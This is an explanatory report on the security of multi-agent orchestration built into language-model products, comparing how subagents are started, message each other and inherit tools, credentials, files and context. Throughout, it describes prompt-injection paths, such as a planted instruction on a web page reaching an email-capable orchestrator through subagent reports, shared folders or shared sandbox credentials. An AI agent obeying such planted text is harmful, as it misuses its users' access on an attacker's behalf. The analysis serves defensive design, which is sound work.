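# Security of multi-agent orchestration built into language models

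## What built-in orchestration is and why it matters for security

In multi-agent orchestration, one language model divides a task, gives the parts to other models or copies of itself, and combines their results. For some years, companies that wanted this wrote a program to manage it. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, now provide this as a built-in feature. A customer sends one request, and the model decides whether to start helpers, how many to start, and what each one should do.

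That convenience makes the system harder to secure. Each helper reads text that may come from strangers and acts with permissions that someone granted for a particular purpose. When a model chooses the helpers during the run, nobody can list beforehand which helper will read which text and which will act on it.

### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until a task is done. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model combines the user's request and some standing instructions into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs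 it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

The model only produces text, and other software carries out the action. A permission check can therefore run outside the model, where no wording can override it. However, the tool result is added to the same prompt as the user's instructions.

Everything the model works from has to fit in its context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can use in one call, including both input and output. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, as Bolin notes, and each result takes up room. To save room, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length. An agent can also start a subagent, another agent that does part of its task. The subagent fills its own context window with search results or source code and returns only a summary.

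Engineers call the software around the model a harness. According to Anthropic's glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The harness gives the model access to files, runs its commands, loads its memory and enforces permissions. To reach outside services, it can connect to an MCP server, a program that offers tools to a model through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. Such servers might let an agent read a team's Slack messages or query a database. The harness's own protections may not cover these servers. In January 2026, the Codex sandbox, a restricted area for running commands, covered only Codex's own shell tool. According to Bolin, tools from MCP servers had to enforce their own guardrails.

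### Three layers of built-in orchestration

Orchestration is built in when the customer has written no orchestration code and the delegation comes from the model's training, the developer's API (the interface through which customers' programs call the model) or the developer's harness.

Training is the deepest layer of built-in orchestration. A developer can train a model to recognise when a task has separable parts and to request a subagent without being prompted. The model only produces text, so other software has to start the subagent. It is also hard for an outsider to tell whether training caused a decision to delegate. OpenAI's API, for example, adds its own instructions about delegation to the model's input, so the decision might come from training, from those instructions, or from both.

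In the API layer, the developer's servers run the delegation. As of December 2026, a customer of OpenAI could switch on a multi-agent setting in a request, and the model could then create subagents, message them and wait for their results "without requiring your application to implement orchestration". The customer's program sees these steps in the response but does not carry them out. It still runs the customer's own tools, whichever agent calls them. The customer can add a message about when to delegate, which supplements OpenAI's instructions but does not replace them.

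The third layer is the harness that the developer ships as a product. Claude Code, as Anthropic documented it in December 2026, came with subagents for jobs such as exploring code and planning, and users could define more. The boundary of this layer is slightly unclear because Anthropic also sells Claude Code's agent loop separately. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a software kit with which customers run the loop inside their own applications. Orchestration in such an application is still built in if the model decides when to delegate, using what the kit provides, but not if the customer's program decides which agent runs next.

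A single product can use all three layers. It matters which layer a safeguard belongs to, because training makes a behaviour more or less likely, while code in an API or a harness can block an action outright if someone has written it to do so.

### Frameworks in which the customer writes the control flow

In the older arrangement, customers use a framework, a code library for assembling a system out of model calls. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, first published in December 2024, distinguished workflows, in which prewritten code fixes the path through the models and tools, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and chooses its tools. Many engineers have since adopted this distinction. The article also described a pattern called orchestrator-workers, in which a central model breaks down a task, delegates the pieces and synthesises the results. Vendors now supply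 something very close to this pattern, but in 2024 Anthropic presented it as something for customers to build.

Whether orchestration counts as "built-in" therefore depends on who supplies the delegation, and the behaviour may look the same either way. Systems that use a framework can also let the model make some of the choices. According to *Workflow vs. Agent*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, OpenAI's Agents SDK lets customers script the order of agents or leave it to the model, and many real systems mix the two.

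Customers who write the control flow themselves can inspect it. A reviewer can read the program, draw a graph of which agents can call which, and delete any edge that looks dangerous. Built-in orchestration creates a new graph on each run, so a reviewer can't check it in advance. OpenAI recommends a single agent to customers who need "a fixed, deterministic execution graph".

Customer-written systems can also be insecure. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (July 2025) demonstrated attacks on such systems, and the security firm judged that most frameworks of the time were not secure enough by default. Customers can inspect the systems they write, but this helps only if they do it, and Anthropic had warned that frameworks can hide the underlying prompts and responses from their users.

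### Two borderline cases

If a company's programmer sets up one model call to write advertising copy and a second to translate it, the result is a workflow rather than built-in orchestration. The programmer fixed the sequence, and neither call can add a step, start a helper or skip the translation. It would still be a workflow if the vendor had written the sequence, because no agent divides the task.

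The harder case is a single agent that calls a search tool which itself uses a model. Searching and delegating look alike from the calling agent's side, because in both cases it sends a request as text and gets a result back as text. Anthropic lists "spawn a subagent" as a tool, alongside searching the web and reading a file. The search tool's model is a subagent, whatever the vendor calls it, if it works in its own loop, choosing queries, opening pages and deciding when it has enough. If the tool only calls the model once to condense the search results, there is no second agent.

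Both cases fall outside the definition but still have the security problem. A hostile sentence on a web page can remain in a condensed search result, and one in the advertising copy passes directly into the translator's prompt. Built-in orchestration adds agents that can do more in response to such a sentence, which can reach them by routes that nobody specified in advance.

### Prompt injection

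Prompt injection is an attack in which a language model follows text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) attributes it to a basic property of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system. For example, an airline customer might type a message into the airline's support chatbot to try to override its refund rules. The airline's instructions and the customer's message are in the same prompt, and the attack succeeds if the model gives the customer's message more weight than the airline intended.

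Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party who never interacts with the system directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter has done nothing wrong and notices nothing odd. NIST points out that the victim of an indirect attack is often the system's own user.

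David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can fix the cause of SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train it to favour some sources over others and can mark outside text as data, but David C thinks these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have. They may reduce the risk without ever eliminating it. If he is right, a system's security depends heavily on what a deceived agent is able to do.

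### Privilege and the confused deputy

Security engineers call that ability privilege. NIST's security glossary defines a *privilege* as a right that gives someone access to an otherwise restricted resource. A payroll clerk, for example, has a privilege that a receptionist lacks if only the clerk's login opens the salary records. An agent's privileges include its tools, its credentials, the files it can reach and its network access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) explains that an injection that does little harm to a tightly confined agent could expose data or change systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

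Privilege escalation usually means gaining higher-level permissions on a system or network, which is how MITRE defines it in its catalogue of attack techniques. For example, a temporary worker might exploit a faulty setting to become an administrator. The term needs a wider definition for agents, because an instruction can also gain more authority than its source had without anyone bypassing a permission check.

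The classic precaution is least privilege. NIST's *least privilege* entry defines it as restricting users, and processes acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. NCSC New Zealand's *Critical Controls* applies this to people who need administrator rights, who should have a separate account for that work and use one with fewer rights for everyday tasks. A malicious email attachment opened from the everyday account can then do less damage.

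Least privilege does not prevent every misuse, because some programs need real power to do their jobs and can misapply it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at a commercial computing service. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users choose a file to receive debugging output. One user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the company lost its billing information.

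No permission check failed in this story, and the user's rights never changed. The compiler had authority from two sources, its owner and its user, and had no way to specify which it was using for each file. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is led to misuse it by someone who lacks that authority. Outside computing, an example is a receptionist with the office keys who unlocks a room for a courier with a forged delivery slip.

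David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy's remedy was to attach the authority to the request, so that the compiler would write the debugging file using only a permission the user had supplied. A model has no equally firm way to keep its principals apart. David C instead recommends a rule from an online exchange between two developers, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of any party whose information it processes. An agent reading email from strangers would then have only the tools one would give a stranger.

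### What delegation adds

Suppose an orchestrator, the agent that divides a task and assigns the parts, can change a company's source code. It sends a subagent to read a public web page on which someone has planted an instruction. The orchestrator sees only the subagent's report, not the page itself. Trail of Bits identifies the danger as a high-privilege agent trusting unchecked output from a low-privilege one, which makes the orchestrator a "confused deputy" that uses its privileges on behalf of whoever planted the instruction.

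How far the planted instruction gets depends partly on the subagent's access. A subagent that inherits the orchestrator's access can change the code directly, whereas one with read-only access can only pass the instruction on in its report. It also depends on whose instructions the subagent treats as authoritative when another model assigns its task and a stranger wrote the text it reads.

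## Which forms of delegation come with current models

A planted instruction can only travel along routes that a product provides. Those routes depend on which agents can start others, which can exchange messages, how many layers of agents are allowed and how results come back, and current products differ on all of these. OpenAI's and Anthropic's customer guides mostly cover settings and don't explain how the models learned to delegate. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has published a method for training models to delegate.

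### Learned delegation in Kimi K2.5

Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that learned by trial and error when to split a task. In the resulting system, Agent Swarm, one orchestrator creates subagents without predefined roles, chooses a speciality for each, runs them in parallel and combines their results.

Moonshot's method is Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the only reward is for a good answer, an orchestrator can settle into doing everything itself. It then starts so few subagents that it never discovers when they would help, a failure that Moonshot calls serial collapse. A bonus for starting subagents counters this but creates a new problem, because the orchestrator can collect the bonus by starting many subagents without dividing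 the work sensibly. Moonshot therefore added another bonus for subtasks that subagents complete. The full reward for a solution *y* to a task *x* is:

r_PARL(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

Here r_parallel rewards starting subagents, r_finish rewards the share of subtasks they finish, and r_perf rewards the quality of the final answer. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end delegation increases the reward only if it improves the answer.

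None of these terms directly rewards the orchestrator for doubting a subagent's report. A misleading report lowers the orchestrator's reward only if it makes the final answer worse, and an agent can follow an attacker's instruction without making the answer worse. For example, it can summarise a web page correctly and also send a file to a stranger. Moonshot may train for resistance to such attacks separately.

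During PARL, Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen copies of the model from an earlier stage of training. If five subagents search for an answer and the final answer is wrong, four of them may still have done good work, and penalising all five would discourage it. Likewise, the final answer can be correct even if a subagent made a mistake. Training the orchestrator and subagents together also tends to be unstable. The training process instead treats the subagents' reports as observations from the environment, much like search results. Moonshot began with small models as subagents to save computation and later moved to larger ones.

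The orchestrator also has to learn which ways of dividing a task save time. Moonshot measures this in critical steps, which count only the slowest subagent in each parallel group:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

In each stage *t*, S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes, usually one, and S_sub,i is the number that subagent *i* takes. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage takes 31 critical steps, the orchestrator's one plus the slowest subagent's 30. Splitting the longest job into two jobs of 15 steps would reduce the total to 16, while splitting the 10-step job would save nothing. Moonshot's limit on critical steps therefore favors balancing the work and gives no advantage to starting subagents that don't shorten the longest job.

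Moonshot's training tasks were hard to finish one step at a time. Some required searching many independent sources, some required following several lines of reasoning before combining them, and others involved long documents or bulk downloads. The prompts never told the model to work in parallel, but it gradually did so more during training, and its accuracy rose as well.

On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that take many web searches to answer, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single K2.5 agent scored 60.6%. Much of that gap may come from the limits of a single context window. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its history as the window filled, its score rose to 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm. On WideSearch, which requires gathering many separate facts, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent scored 72.7%. The swarm led by 16.7 points on Moonshot's own benchmark, but Moonshot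 designed those tasks to reward parallel work.

The gain in speed is larger, with the swarm reaching a given WideSearch score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent and saving the most time at the highest target score. These figures measure waiting time, not total computation, which can rise with every extra subagent. According to Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, a swarm can have up to 100 subagents and make up to 1,500 tool calls on a task.

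K2.5 has a single orchestrator with a layer of subagents below it, and only output relevant to the task returns to the orchestrator. Moonshot AI has since released newer models, including the 2.8-trillion-parameter *Kimi K3*. The swarm's scores and scale are for K2.5 and may not hold for its successors.

### The agent tree in OpenAI's Responses API

The OpenAI interface described in the previous section is the Responses API. In November 2026, its multi-agent setting was in beta and worked with GPT-6.2 Astra and several other models. The setting gives the model six actions for managing other agents:

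- `spawn_agent` creates a subagent and assigns its first task.
- `send_message` leaves a message for an existing agent without starting a new turn, the stretch of work an agent does before it stops.
- `followup_task` gives an existing subagent more work and starts or resumes its turn.
- `wait_agent` makes the calling agent wait for an update in its mailbox.
- `interrupt_agent` stops another agent's current turn but keeps its context.
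- `list_agents` returns the current tree, with each agent's status and latest task message.

Every agent can start subagents. The orchestrator is named `/root`, and every other agent has a path that shows which agent started it. If the root starts a reviewer and the reviewer starts a tester, the tester's path is `/root/reviewer/tester`.

Agents can apparently message agents in other branches of the tree. OpenAI describes the recipient of `send_message` as an existing agent and does not restrict it to the sender's own subagents. A researcher working for the root could therefore message the reviewer's tester directly. The API always delivers a subagent's final response, however, to the agent that started that subagent, and does so immediately. The root combines the results and answers the customer.

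By default, up to three subagents can be active at once across the whole tree, including subagents of subagents but not the root. A customer can raise this limit, and the API sets no upper bound. The API also sets no fixed limit on the depth of the tree or the total number of subagents in a run, so a run with the default setting could create hundreds, as long as no more than three were active at once. The API's usual setting for capping tool calls does not work in this mode.

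The API adds instructions that describe the root as the primary agent in a team whose agents are all "equally intelligent and capable" and have the same tools. The instructions also explain how to start agents and pass messages, how many agents can be active, and that the root can choose how much of its context to copy into a new subagent. Each subagent is told that its final response will go to its parent.

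Each incoming message has a type, a task name, a sender and text. The type shows whether it is a new task, an ordinary message or a final answer. But the instructions include no guidance on how far an agent should trust what another agent writes.

OpenAI's examples of instructions a customer might add include banning subagents unless the user asks for them and encouraging their use whenever parallel work would materially improve speed or quality. Neither instruction changes the API's limits.

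### A delegated comparison from start to finish

In one of OpenAI's programming examples, a customer wants to compare two project proposals, alpha and beta. The customer's program has a tool called `get_proposal`, which returns a proposal's estimated duration and level of risk.

The program sends the API a request with the multi-agent setting switched on. The request contains the question, a description of the tool, and an instruction for the root to use a separate subagent for each proposal. The root calls `spawn_agent` twice. The API creates the subagents and sends the root their paths.

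The root then has to stop without waiting for the subagents. With the ordinary web requests used in the example, OpenAI's response ends only when every agent has finished or paused for a result from the customer's program. That result can arrive only in the next request. If the root waited for subagents that were waiting for such a result, the response would never end.

Each subagent now requests a `get_proposal` call, one for alpha and the other for beta, and pauses. The response ends with two outstanding tool calls, and the program runs both. According to the results, alpha would take six weeks at medium risk, and beta eight weeks at low risk. The program puts the earlier history and both results in a new request, labeling each result with the identifier of its call.

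The subagents resume and write reports on what they found. The API delivers each report to the root as a final answer from the named subagent. The root compares the two reports and writes the answer for the customer, for example that alpha is two weeks faster but riskier. The example program shows the user only the root's text and logs the subagents' text separately.

The root relies on its subagents' reports, so if the first subagent wrongly reported alpha's risk as low, the root might repeat the mistake. Another version of the example guards against this by having the root look up alpha itself and check the comparison against the result. This is easy for two short records, but an orchestrator that rereads everything its subagents read loses most of the benefit of delegating.

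A customer can avoid the pause by using a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and carries data both ways. The customer's program then sends each tool result into the running response as soon as it is ready, so the subagent waiting for that result can continue while the others work.

### OpenAI's Agents API

OpenAI also has an Agents API, in which a customer creates a session and OpenAI's harness manages the agents. In October 2026, the harness supplied tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt subagents. As in the Responses API, the main agent decides how to use them and combines the results. The default limit is higher, with up to six subagents running at once, not counting the main agent.

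OpenAI publishes less about the shape of this tree. Its guide gives no maximum depth and does not specify whether a subagent can start another. The record of each subagent's creation identifies the agent that requested it. This is weak evidence that subagents can also make such requests, since the information would be most useful if they could.

The harness reports each coordination action as a separate event, which a customer's program can easily misread. A completed "create" action means only that the subagent exists, and a completed "wait" action does not prove that the subagent has finished its task. The program has to read the main agent's response to get the combined result.

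### Subagents and forks in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding product offers several kinds of delegation with different rules. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, as of November 2026, describes the ordinary kind. Each type of subagent has a short description, which Claude compares with the current task to decide whether to delegate. Two built-in types, Explore and Plan, can read code but have no tools for writing or editing files. A general-purpose subagent has more tools and can make changes. Users can also request a subagent by name.

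An ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context, so it does not see the earlier conversation, and Claude writes it a message describing the task. A subagent started from the main conversation normally runs in the background, so Claude and the user can carry on. The subagent's result arrives later as a notification.

A subagent can start others, up to three layers below the main conversation. For example, a reviewer might start a separate verifier for each bug it finds. At the third layer, the harness removes the tool for starting subagents, so the agent has to do the remaining work itself. Users can change the depth limit, and a limit of one stops subagents from starting others.

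In an interactive terminal session, each nested subagent reports to its parent, and only the top subagent's summary reaches the main conversation. Text that a third-layer subagent reads on a web page therefore reaches the main conversation through three successive reports. Each report may drop a hostile sentence or repeat it in the words of an agent closer to the user. If the sentence does reach the main conversation, little there shows where it came from.

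The harness blocks new subagents when 20 are already running, except in sessions that use a setting called ultracode. Resuming a finished subagent skips the check, so the number running can exceed 20. As in the Responses API, there is no limit on the total number of subagents in a session.

Claude can resume most finished subagents by sending them a message, except Explore and Plan, which work only once. A resumed subagent keeps its full history, including everything its tools returned. If it read a planted instruction during the first task, that instruction is still in its context for the second.

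Subagents with the messaging tool can contact other agents without going through the main conversation, and a new subagent receives a list of any agents that already have names. If one subagent resumes another in an interactive session, the first normally receives the result. Its report may then be the only account of the exchange that reaches the main conversation.

A fork is a subagent that inherits the whole conversation so far and has the same instructions, tools and model as its parent. It suits work that would otherwise need a long explanation, such as writing tests for changes the user has just discussed. Forks can also try several approaches from the same starting point. A fork's tool calls stay out of the parent conversation, which receives only the final result. Because a fork begins with the same text as its parent, the system can reuse earlier computation, so a fork needs less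 new computation than a fresh subagent for work that requires the same context.

By November 2026, Claude could start forks on its own by default. Users can also start one with a command. A fork cannot create another fork.

### Agent teams

A Claude Code agent team consists of several full sessions working side by side. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* described the feature in October 2026 as experimental and off by default. The main session leads the team and starts the others, called teammates. Each teammate has its own context and receives a task from the lead, but not the lead's conversation history.

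Teammates can message each other by name without going through the lead, and the user can message any of them too. Each agent has a mailbox file on the user's computer. Claude Code writes each message to the recipient's file, then delivers it automatically. To reach the whole team, an agent has to send each member a separate message. When a teammate finishes, the lead receives a notification that includes the teammate's final answer.

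Most teams also share a task list. The lead adds tasks to it. Each task is pending, in progress or complete, and can depend on other tasks. The lead can assign a task to a teammate, or a teammate that has finished its work can take the next available one. Claude Code uses a file lock while an agent claims a task, so two teammates cannot take the same one.

Anthropic suggests teams for problems where agents benefit from challenging each other. For instance, if an app keeps disconnecting, five teammates can investigate different explanations and try to disprove one another's. Subagents could investigate the same explanations, but the main agent would usually have to relay their arguments.

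Teammates' freedom to message each other also creates a security risk. If one teammate reads a hostile web page, it can pass the page's claims to any other teammate, so the delegation tree no longer shows the path that information took. The lead may see only a final answer that several agents have already discussed.

Teammates cannot create teams or add teammates, but they can start ordinary subagents. The number of teammates has no hard limit, but Anthropic recommends starting with three to five because each one adds cost and coordination work.

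Once a user has enabled agent teams, Claude can form a team without being asked. In an interactive session, if Claude starts a subagent from the main conversation and gives it a name, the subagent usually becomes a teammate. Claude may choose to name it so that it can send messages later, and Claude Code does not ask the user to confirm the launch. A developer who expected a helper that reports to one agent may instead get a teammate that can message every other member of the team.

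### Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's API service for building and running agents. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced in May that developers could use multi-agent orchestration in the service. Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions* describes that first version, in which a coordinator could delegate only to agents the customer had listed in advance. The customer could list up to 20 agents, and the coordinator could run several copies of each.

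By November 2026, Anthropic recommended a newer format that leaves more of the delegation to the model. Under Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the main agent can still use the customer's list, but it can also define new subagents as it works, which Anthropic calls inline agents. Inline agents use the main agent's model and tools, and they are on by default. Customers who want to restrict delegation to the agents they listed have to turn inline agents off explicitly, including when they move an older agent to the new format.

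Delegation is one level deep, so a customer cannot list an agent that has its own delegation settings as a subagent. Subagents work in separate conversations called threads, and a session can have up to 25 of them. Idle threads count towards this limit until the customer archives them. The main agent can return to any thread with a follow-up, and the subagent remembers its earlier work.

The new format also introduced dynamic workflows, which are on by default too. In these workflows, the main agent writes a program that runs many agents in phases. For a large set of contracts, the program might give each contract to one agent, then have a second agent check its findings. Anthropic's servers run the program in the background, and it passes results between agents without the main agent reading each one.

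Code determines the path through the agents, as in a conventional workflow, but a model writes that code during the session, so no programmer can review it in advance. The main agent decides when to start a run, without an approval step. A customer can ask the model to describe its plan and wait, but the service does not enforce that request. The main agent cannot send follow-up messages to agents inside a run, and these agents do not count towards the 25-thread limit.

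The same format includes an advisor, a second model that the main agent can consult when it is planning, stuck or reviewing its work. The advisor is off by default. When it is consulted, the service sends it the main conversation so far and returns its advice, while the main agent keeps doing the work. Subagents cannot consult the advisor, and each consultation ends after one reply.

### Defaults in late 2026

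The limits are not directly comparable. OpenAI's limits of three and six apply to subagents working at the same time, so a finished subagent makes room for another. Anthropic's limit of 25 in Managed Agents also includes idle subagents. A product with a low limit can still create a large tree of subagents. The Responses API has the lowest default in the table, but it is the only product whose developer states that depth has no fixed limit.

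| Product and date of documentation | Who starts agents | Who can message whom | Depth below the main agent | Number allowed by default | How results return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 Agent Swarm, February 2026 | Orchestrator | Orchestrator assigns tasks; subagents report back | One layer in the published design | Up to 100 subagents reported | Relevant output goes to the orchestrator |
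| OpenAI Responses API, November 2026 | Any agent | Any existing agent, apparently | No fixed limit | 3 active at once; no fixed total | Final response goes to the parent |
| OpenAI Agents API, October 2026 | Main agent; unclear for subagents | Main agent and subagents; other routes unclear | Not stated | 6 running at once | Main agent combines results |
| Claude Code subagents, November 2026 | Main agent, user, or subagents above the depth limit | Parent and subagent; also other agents by name or identifier | 3 layers | 20 running at once, with exceptions; no fixed total | Summary goes to the parent, or a notification to the main conversation |
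| Claude Code agent teams, October 2026 (off by default) | Lead starts teammates | Any member to any other | One layer of teammates, which can start subagents | No hard limit on teammates | Final answer goes to the lead in a notification |
| Managed Agents subagents, November 2026 | Main agent | Main agent and its subagents | One layer | 25 threads, including idle ones | Report goes to the main agent |
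| Managed Agents dynamic workflows, November 2026 | A program that the main agent writes | The program passes results; no follow-ups from the main agent | Set by the program's phases, with separate run limits | Outside the 25-thread limit | The program combines results |

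## What a subagent inherits

The routes between agents determine which agents a planted instruction can reach. What an agent can then do depends on what it received when it started.

A subagent can inherit four things from its orchestrator. Tools are the actions the subagent can request, such as searching the web or sending an email. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let it use outside services. The environment is the computer or sandbox where the subagent's commands run, including its files. Context is the text the subagent starts with, which can include the earlier conversation, a project's standing instructions and notes from previous sessions.

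Separating agents in one of these ways leaves them connected in the others. OpenAI and Anthropic both give each subagent its own context, which keeps one agent's search results out of another's prompt. But if two agents share a folder, one can save a web page there and the other can open it. Separate folders stop agents from overwriting each other's work, but an agent that can post to Slack can still send its files to someone else. Even an agent without an email tool may be able to send data out if it can run shell commands with network access.

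### OpenAI's defaults

In OpenAI's Responses API, as of November 2026, every agent in the tree has the tools and the model named in the customer's request, so a customer who adds an email tool for the root also gives it to every subagent. If the tool is a function in the customer's own program, that program runs it and can hide the password from the agents. A deceived subagent then can't steal the password, but it can still use the tool to send email.

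Context is more flexible, because the parent model chooses how much of its own to pass on each time it starts a subagent. The customer therefore can't know in advance whether a subagent will start with a short task description or with a long conversation that may already contain hostile text. In OpenAI's sample output, the root passes on all of its context.

In the Agents API, by contrast, subagents inherit the session's MCP tools along with their credentials, the list of allowed tools and the web search settings, according to OpenAI's October 2026 documentation. If the customer provides an environment, the main agent and all its subagents share that environment's files and command-line tools. Starting a subagent does not create a new environment, and OpenAI warns that agents editing the same files must coordinate their changes.

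Subagents in the Agents API cannot use function tools, which run in the customer's own program. If a customer offers email as a function tool, only the main agent can call it, but if the customer connects the same email service through an MCP server, every subagent can send messages. A programmer might choose between the two for convenience without realising that the choice also affects which agents can send data out. OpenAI doesn't present the restriction as a safeguard, and a subagent with a command line may have other ways to reach the network.

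Codex lets developers define their own types of subagent in a file. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, as of December 2026, the file must include a name, a description and instructions. If it omits the settings for sandbox mode, MCP servers or skills, the subagent inherits them from the parent session. A developer could instruct a "documentation reader" only to read but, by omitting the MCP servers setting, give it every MCP server the parent has.

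### Claude Code's two filters

According to Anthropic's November 2026 description, an ordinary Claude Code subagent gets the main conversation's tools, except those removed by two filters. The first filter applies to every ordinary subagent and removes tools for asking the user questions, ending the conversation, scheduling a later wake-up and starting a workflow, among others. The second applies to subagents running in the background, as they do by default, and leaves them about twenty built-in tools and every MCP tool.

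Those twenty or so tools include the ones an attacker would most want, which fetch web pages, edit files, run shell commands and message other agents. The filters seem meant to stop a subagent from interrupting the user or taking control of the session. They don't separate agents that read untrusted text from agents that can act on it, so a developer who wants that separation has to set it up.

A fork skips both filters and receives its parent's exact set of tools. Any hostile text in the parent's conversation comes too.

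A subagent can also have access that its parent lacks. Its definition can connect it to an MCP server that is unavailable in the main conversation, and Claude Code disconnects the server when the subagent finishes. Someone reviewing only the main agent's tools would miss this access. If the definition instead names a server that the session already uses, the subagent shares the existing connection.

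Subagents normally start in the main conversation's working directory. A subagent's definition can specify a separate copy of the code, but this setting doesn't always take effect. For example, a named subagent that becomes a teammate works in the main directory despite this setting.

An ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context, to which both its parent and the harness add content. According to Anthropic, the task prompt is the only content a parent passes to a fresh subagent in the Agent SDK, the software kit built on Claude Code's agent loop. The harness also gives most Claude Code subagents the project's CLAUDE.md files, which hold standing instructions, and a snapshot of the code repository with its recent commits. The Explore and Plan subagents skip both at startup. No ordinary subagent receives the main conversation's automatic memory.

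A developer can give a subagent its own memory, a folder that persists between sessions. Each time the subagent starts, Claude Code adds up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main memory file to the subagent's instructions. Turning on memory also turns on the tools for reading, writing and editing files, so that the subagent can maintain its notes. This can give a read-only subagent the ability to write files, even though the setting appears to concern only context.

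### Shared sandboxes and credentials in Managed Agents

Anthropic documented in November 2026 that all agents in a Claude Managed Agents session use the same sandbox, files and credentials, even when they have separate threads.

A subagent's tools depend on how the customer set it up. An agent that the customer defined and listed in advance keeps its own tools and MCP servers. An inline agent uses the main agent's tools and servers, and the customer cannot restrict them for an individual inline agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, every subagent in the service's first version had its own tools. In the newer format, subagents get the main agent's tools by default.

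A vault holds one end user's credentials for outside services. Once the customer attaches it to a session, it applies to every thread, but an agent can use a credential only if its list of tools includes the matching service. In one of Anthropic's examples, a lead agent has a researcher that connects to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The GitHub credential is available throughout the session, but the lead cannot use it because only the researcher's definition includes the GitHub server.

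This arrangement works less well for credentials stored as environment variables, the named values that programs read when they run. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, as of December 2026, the sandbox contains only a placeholder for such a credential, and the service replaces it with the real value when a request leaves the sandbox. No agent sees the real value, but because all agents share the sandbox, any agent that can run commands there can apparently send a request that uses the credential.

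The customer can limit which sites receive the key's real value, and Anthropic strongly recommends doing so. This limit prevents an agent from sending the key to an attacker's server, but not from misusing it at an approved site. Some services exchange a stored secret for a temporary token. The token returns to the sandbox in readable form, where other agents may find it. Anthropic advises customers to make the exchange themselves and store the token in the vault.

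These placeholders still improve on a common older design. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that many harnesses run in the same container as the files they work on, which puts the agent and any code it runs next to the user's credentials. Managed Agents keeps the harness outside the sandbox, which protects credentials from code running inside it but doesn't divide them among the agents that use it.

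| Product and date of documentation | Tools | Credentials | Files and environment | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses API, November 2026 | All tools in the request | Depend on the tool; the customer's program can keep its own | Depend on the tools | As much of the parent's as the parent chooses |
| OpenAI Agents API, October 2026 | MCP tools and web search, but no function tools | Inherited with the MCP tools | Shared, if the customer provides an environment | Separate |
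| Claude Code ordinary subagent, November 2026 | Main conversation's tools after two filters | Existing MCP connections shared | Main conversation's working directory | Task message and usually project files, without the conversation |
| Claude Code fork, November 2026 | Parent's exact tools | Available through the same tools | Same directory, unless Claude requests a separate copy | Parent's whole conversation |
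| Managed Agents, listed subagent, November 2026 | Its own | Shared vault | Shared sandbox and files | Separate thread |
| Managed Agents, inline subagent, November 2026 | Main agent's | Shared vault | Shared sandbox and files | Separate thread |

### An example with four agents

Suppose a company asks an orchestrator to find a new supplier and email a shortlist to a manager. The orchestrator starts three subagents. One researches suppliers on the web, one reads the company's contracts, and one drafts the shortlist.

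When a customer's request to the Responses API includes tools for reading the web and sending email, every agent gets both. In a system of four agents, all four can then read hostile text and send data out. An attacker needs only one of them to read a planted instruction and follow it.

The company could instead let only the researcher read the web and only the orchestrator send email, so that none of the four agents can do both. A planted instruction would then work only if the researcher included it in its report and the orchestrator acted on it, so two models would have to fail instead of one. This is safer, but text from the web page can still reach the orchestrator through the report. The orchestrator has also received the contract reader's findings, so it may know the company's confidential prices. Even if the researcher passes on no instruction, it may report a false statement from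 the page as fact, and the orchestrator may act on it.

Sharing files weakens the separation further. If the researcher saves web pages in a folder that all four agents use, any of them can open the original text. The orchestrator can then read the hostile text directly and send email, so the number of agents that can do both rises from 0 to 1.

Shared credentials can undo the separation between agents. Suppose the sandbox holds a usable credential for the company's email service and all four agents can run commands there. Each can then send email without the email tool, and the count is back to 4 of 4. The company's list of tools would still show one agent that reads the web and another that sends email, so anyone checking the separation would also have to look at the folder and the sandbox.

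### A study of inherited memory

In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) study how a problem in one agent spreads to the agents it starts. They assume that an attacker has already compromised one agent, for example through prompt injection, and ask whether the software around the agents contains the damage.

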